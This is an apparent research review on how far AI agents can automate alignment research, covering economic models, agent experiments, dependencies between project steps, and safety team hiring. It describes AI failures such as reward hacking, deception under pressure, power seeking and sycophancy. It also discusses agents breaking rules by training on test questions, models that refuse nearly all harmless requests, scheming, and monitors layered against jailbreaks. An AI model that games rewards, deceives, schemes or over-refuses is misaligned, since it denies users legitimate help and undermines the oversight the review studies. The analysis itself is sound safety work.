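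Estimated gains from AI are also lower for whole jobs than for single tasks. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025 and 2 by March 2026. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that AI sped up the tasks for which seven METR technical staff used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. Complementarity between tasks could explain this difference, but so could people's tendency to give AI the tasks it does best. The two groups also differ, and METR suspects that the highest survey answers are too high.

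### What weaker agents can't reach

All of these models treat a faster coder as someone who does more of the same work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead assume that AI agents can make some discoveries and not others, however long they try. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. Agents can reach apples only up to a certain height, while people can reach them all but pick fewer per dollar.

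If agents can reach a share λ of the apples, the share that remains on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second.

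Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). The table shows the share of all apples picked at three budgets.

| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 18% | 52% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% | 92% |

The agents are far ahead at small budgets, but people overtake them at a budget of about 9. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 on agents and the rest on people. Doubling the agents' budget from 10 to 20 gains almost nothing, which is why Cunningham and Shetty say that running an agent twice doesn't produce twice the labour.

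The equation would also describe a laboratory with many average researchers and one excellent one, if the excellent one had some ideas that the others never would. Ngo and his critics disagree about whether such ideas exist, and the model includes them by assumption.

The bottleneck models imply that faster coding speeds up all later research. But in the apple-picking model, a new agent causes a single jump in progress, and then people make progress at the same proportional rate as before until a better agent arrives. Real progress may be smoother, since companies release new models often, people also use AI as an assistant, and a human discovery can put new apples within the agents' reach.

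Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Most were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy called them real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method that people devised, cut it by 21%.

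These comparisons are informal, and they judge depth partly by hindsight, since people noticed how deep Muon was after other laboratories had adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty are also unsure of the agents' upper limit, which they put at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Whatever the limit was in March 2026, it is higher now. If it kept pace with the trend Tadepalli uses, in which the length of task AI can complete doubles every 131 days, it would have roughly tripled by October.

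Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

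If engineering had been the only obstacle, removing it should have produced acceptable research, so the rejections suggest that some part of research still needed people in mid-2026. But there were only two projects, and people judging work on their own question may prefer their own approach to it. The rejections are also little evidence of how much faster a person and an agent could work together. These agents had nobody to correct them, whereas a researcher who used them for the engineering could have made the other decisions herself.

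Agents have done much better when they can use a score to check whether they are right. According to Anthropic, their success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. Chen and colleagues' agents also had benchmarks to work against when they beat the safety researchers' ideas. The only test for the projects that Kirgis and colleagues chose was whether experts found the result convincing.

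## Which parts of alignment research depend on each other

AI agents do well at research when they can check their work against a score, but someone has to design the score first. An alignment project may therefore depend more on the person who designs the score than on the people or agents who try to raise it. To decide where to put its best people, a laboratory needs to know, for each step of a project, whether extra effort elsewhere can make up for poor work there.

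### An empirical project from start to finish

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes in full Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which AI agents beat safety researchers at correcting faults in language models. It is a useful example because Chen et al. also varied some of the steps separately. They picked ten failures that a released model might plausibly show, and for each one they chose a small, freely available model with plenty of room to improve.

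Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could read each other's results and code. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

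| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% | 7 |
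| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% | 0 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 0 |
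| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 |

Chen and colleagues began by choosing which failure to work on. Even a perfect fix is worth nothing if the failure never causes harm, so no later step can make up for a poor choice. Other teams can make up for it by choosing differently, unless nobody has thought of the problem. Some dangerous behaviours have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

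The experiment gives direct evidence that trying more methods doesn't make up for having too few benchmarks. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of the usual three. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On three others that the agents never saw, it closed 69% of the gap on one and 2% on another, and made the model worse on the last. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its best method changed the average score on the benchmarks it hadn't seen by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

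Even with several benchmarks, searching harder eventually stopped helping. Chen and colleagues tested some methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave and another scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 2.5, and the winning method scored 2.1. On deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner. The benchmarks may no longer have been able to guide improvement, or these small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. They tested only four methods on each of the two failures, too few to tell which explanation is right.

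Mistakes matter less when choosing a training method, because the team needs only one good method and each bad one takes about an hour to try. But one part of a method doesn't easily replace another. In experiments on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited some runs to plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. These runs closed at most 6% of the gap, whether the agents had to use public datasets as they were or could create their own examples. An unrestricted run closed 23%. Letting agents create their own data didn't make up for a weak training objective, though each condition had only one run.

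Writing and running code is the easiest step to repair, because the agent can see when a program crashes and try again. An agent also costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

A weak check for side effects does more harm when the search is more thorough. In the jailbreak test, the methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, while those that passed closed 29%. Some rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that refuses almost everything. The main experiment's check for general ability was fairly loose. It usually allowed drops of up to 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods.

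The last step is adoption by a company that trains large models. Chen and colleagues had an agent running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits with about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's released version closed 72%. This comparison covers only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that such a small dataset could replace Anthropic's training as a whole.

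Researchers outside the companies can't easily take this step. MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that research and implementation are separate jobs at the leading AI companies. Implementers have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. A better method from outside can't make up for too little implementation work inside the company, although a method that needs 2,400 examples is presumably easier to adopt than one that needs hundreds of thousands.

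### How much the human ideas differed

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

The ideas varied widely in quality. According to Anthropic, the six ideas for deception closed 20% of the gap on average, but the best closed about 68% and the other five averaged about 10%. For reward hacking, social bias and power seeking, none of the ten human ideas both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

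Part of this spread comes from the geometric mean, which gives a decent idea that scores zero on one benchmark the same overall zero as a useless idea. The researcher with the best deception idea avoided a popular training technique for this reason, because it sometimes pushes a model in the wrong direction, and doing so on a single benchmark would have reduced the whole score to zero. Most of the researchers also contributed only one idea, so the scores don't show whether a researcher was good or lucky.

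Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison between people and agents, mainly because only the agents could revise their methods. The human participants may also not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading companies have more time and resources.

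The two best methods for reducing deception support this caution. Both trained the model to give the same honest answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to respond to the statement's truth and not its wording. The agents may have won by refining a similar idea many times. If so, researchers who could also revise their ideas might have closed much of the gap.

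### A theoretical project

The steps in theoretical work depend on each other in a different way. One example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 as a way to judge work that people can't easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. A theorist has to define the debaters' goals and what the judge can do, and prove that honest debaters win under those definitions. Someone then has to decide whether the definitions fit real judges and AI systems, and turn the result into a training method.

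Extra attempts at a proof can make up for weak ones, because only one has to be correct. Checking the attempts takes effort because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, current AI systems sometimes write convincing proofs that are false. But a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

A poor definition is much harder to make up for. If the theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes on small questions, proving ten more theorems with the same assumption doesn't help when the judge does make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar proposals make this assumption. In a safety assessment, one of the small questions might be how far an experiment on a weak model bears on the next, stronger one, and experts may disagree about that. Splitting up the work still helps if each small question is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an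 open question whether that is true.

Experiments can partly replace the missing theory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods such as debate on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. If non-experts who watch a debate usually reach the experts' answer, it matters less that the theorem about debate assumes an unrealistic judge. The experiment can't show whether debate works on questions that no expert can answer, which are the ones debate is meant for.

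Failures also show up sooner in the empirical project, where a poor method was evident within about an hour. A poor definition may show up only when somebody tries to use the theorem, perhaps years later, and every proof that depends on the definition then loses its value. This delay does more harm if Soares is right that adding people can't speed up this kind of work.

### The odds when every part is necessary

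Suppose a project needs five parts, such as a good question, a sound measure, a working method, a reliable check and adoption by a developer. If each part has a 0.8 chance of being good enough, the project succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. If the team makes two independent attempts at each part and can tell which one worked, each part succeeds with probability 0.96 and the project with probability 0.82. Using the same ten attempts on two complete, separate projects gives only a 0.55 chance that at least one succeeds, because a working part from one can't replace a failed part in the other.

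A field could also back several whole solutions that have little in common. If five independent solutions each have a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. That is higher than the 0.33 chance for one careful project that needs all five of its parts to succeed, each with probability 0.8. Someone would still have to recognize which solution worked.

Errors that several attempts share spoil these figures:

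| Plan | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five necessary parts, two attempts at each | 0.82 | 0.55, if half of all failures have a cause that defeats both attempts |
| Five whole solutions, each with a 0.1 chance | 0.41 | 0.19, if all five rest on one assumption that has a 0.2 chance of being true |

In the second row, each solution works half the time if the assumption is true, so each still has a 0.1 chance on its own. Adding more solutions with the same assumption can't raise the total chance of success above 0.2. But shared causes don't reduce the chance of success when all the parts are necessary. If the five parts always succeed or fail together, the project works with probability 0.8 instead of 0.33, because the failures overlap.

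AI agents seem especially likely to share errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. When five agents each started from a different human idea for jailbreaks, their methods were more varied at first, but this extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be similar too, because copies of one model share their training.

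Requiring varied methods may help. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising. The best method for sycophancy then closed 34% of the gap instead of 23%, and the best method for power seeking still closed 41%. In the Petri audits, however, the surprising method was safer for power seeking and less safe for sycophancy.

### Finding ideas and protecting a system

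The psychologist Adam Mastroianni calls a problem "strong-link" if the best results determine the outcome and "weak-link" if the worst ones do. Music is strong-link because people can skip the songs they dislike, while food safety is weak-link because one bad product can kill. He argues that science is strong-link because wrong theories eventually fade while good ones last. He thinks peer review and grant panels treat science as a weak-link problem, and that in keeping out bad work they also keep out some of the best.

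Suppose a field produces 100 results a year, of which two are breakthroughs and ten are wrong. Reviewers stop eight of the wrong results and one of the breakthroughs. If wrong results do no harm, reviewing halves the number of breakthroughs for no benefit. Reviewing is worthwhile only if a wrong result does more than an eighth as much harm as a breakthrough does good.

One reader objected that average quality matters too, because people base ordinary decisions on ordinary studies. Doctors, for example, prescribe common drugs based on research that may be weak. Another reader argued that science can tolerate bad work only because other scientists correct it, and that this correction is itself a weak link. Psychologists went years without trying to repeat each other's experiments, and when they did, many well-known results failed to replicate.

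Mastroianni and Bowkis et al. both mention the ether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Mastroianni counts it among many abandoned theories that did science no lasting damage. Bowkis et al. use it to show how badly experts can judge, noting that physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Both readings are fair, because physics could wait eighteen years and nobody's safety depended on the theory. Alignment researchers may not have that long, since a company could release a dangerous system by relying on a mistaken theory.

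Alignment research contains both kinds of problem. Finding a method is a strong-link problem. A laboratory that received the six human ideas for deception would use the one that closed 68% of the gap, and the other five would have taken only some researchers' time and a few hours of computing.

Protecting a system that the public uses is closer to weak-link work. Suppose a chatbot blocks 99% of attempts at nine kinds of attack and 60% of attempts at a tenth. If attacks are spread evenly, it blocks about 95% of them, but attackers who try every kind and share what works will settle on the tenth, where 40% of their attempts succeed. Perfecting the other nine defences wouldn't lower that rate, but adding an independent monitor that catches 90% of the attacks that get through would cut it to 4%. Defences can therefore substitute for each other only if they protect against the same kind of attack.

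Fixes can also interfere with each other, since a method that reduces one failure may worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore had the agent treat all ten failures in the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 together, and they rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

The decision to release a system can also go wrong when every piece of evidence is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is half as likely if the system is scheming as if it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the results would look equally good whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of scheming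 then falls only to about 9%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it further, but one good test of the theory might lower it substantially.

### The people safety teams lack

If some steps are bottlenecks, we would expect safety teams to be short of people who can do them. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders and funders and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute, but mainly manage people and projects.

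Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with ten to thirty wanted Amplifiers. Few organisations wanted Connectors. Most small organisations existed to pursue the ideas of one Connector, usually the founder.

If roles are complementary, the most useful next hire changes as an organisation grows, which would produce this pattern. But hiring preferences are a poor guide to what the whole field lacks. A founder who wants help with her own idea has little reason to hire someone with a competing one, even if the field would gain from work on both. Alignment could therefore be short of good Connectors even if hardly any organisations advertise for them.

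Splitting the roles can also help when few people are good at everything. Several interviewees at growing organisations had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise. These interviewees looked for managers with good social skills and left questions of research taste to their existing leaders.

In interviews from late 2025, MATS found that organisations turn away promising junior researchers because they have too few senior people to supervise them, even when they have the money to hire them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so hiring more juniors doesn't help. AI tools may make the shortage worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite.

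Organisations still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. That would be a change at Anthropic, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If AI agents work through those directions, good new ones may become scarce.

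Others emphasize management. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Amplifiers are the easiest gap for the field to fill. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists operations staff and experienced managers who can oversee AI-generated work and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

All of this is opinion from a small number of people. MATS describes its later study as a synthesis of impressions, and because it trains researchers, it has a stake in what the field thinks it needs. In 2024 the interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs. The shortage of supervisors is the most credible finding because the interviewees face it every time they hire.

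There is even less evidence on how much AI tools have already helped safety teams. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity as much in safety teams as in other teams. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. They recommend that companies compare safety research with other research by testing AI systems on both and surveying staff. Randomized trials would give better answers but take much more work. They also want companies to record how researchers divide their time, which would help to estimate σ for safety research as well as for coding.
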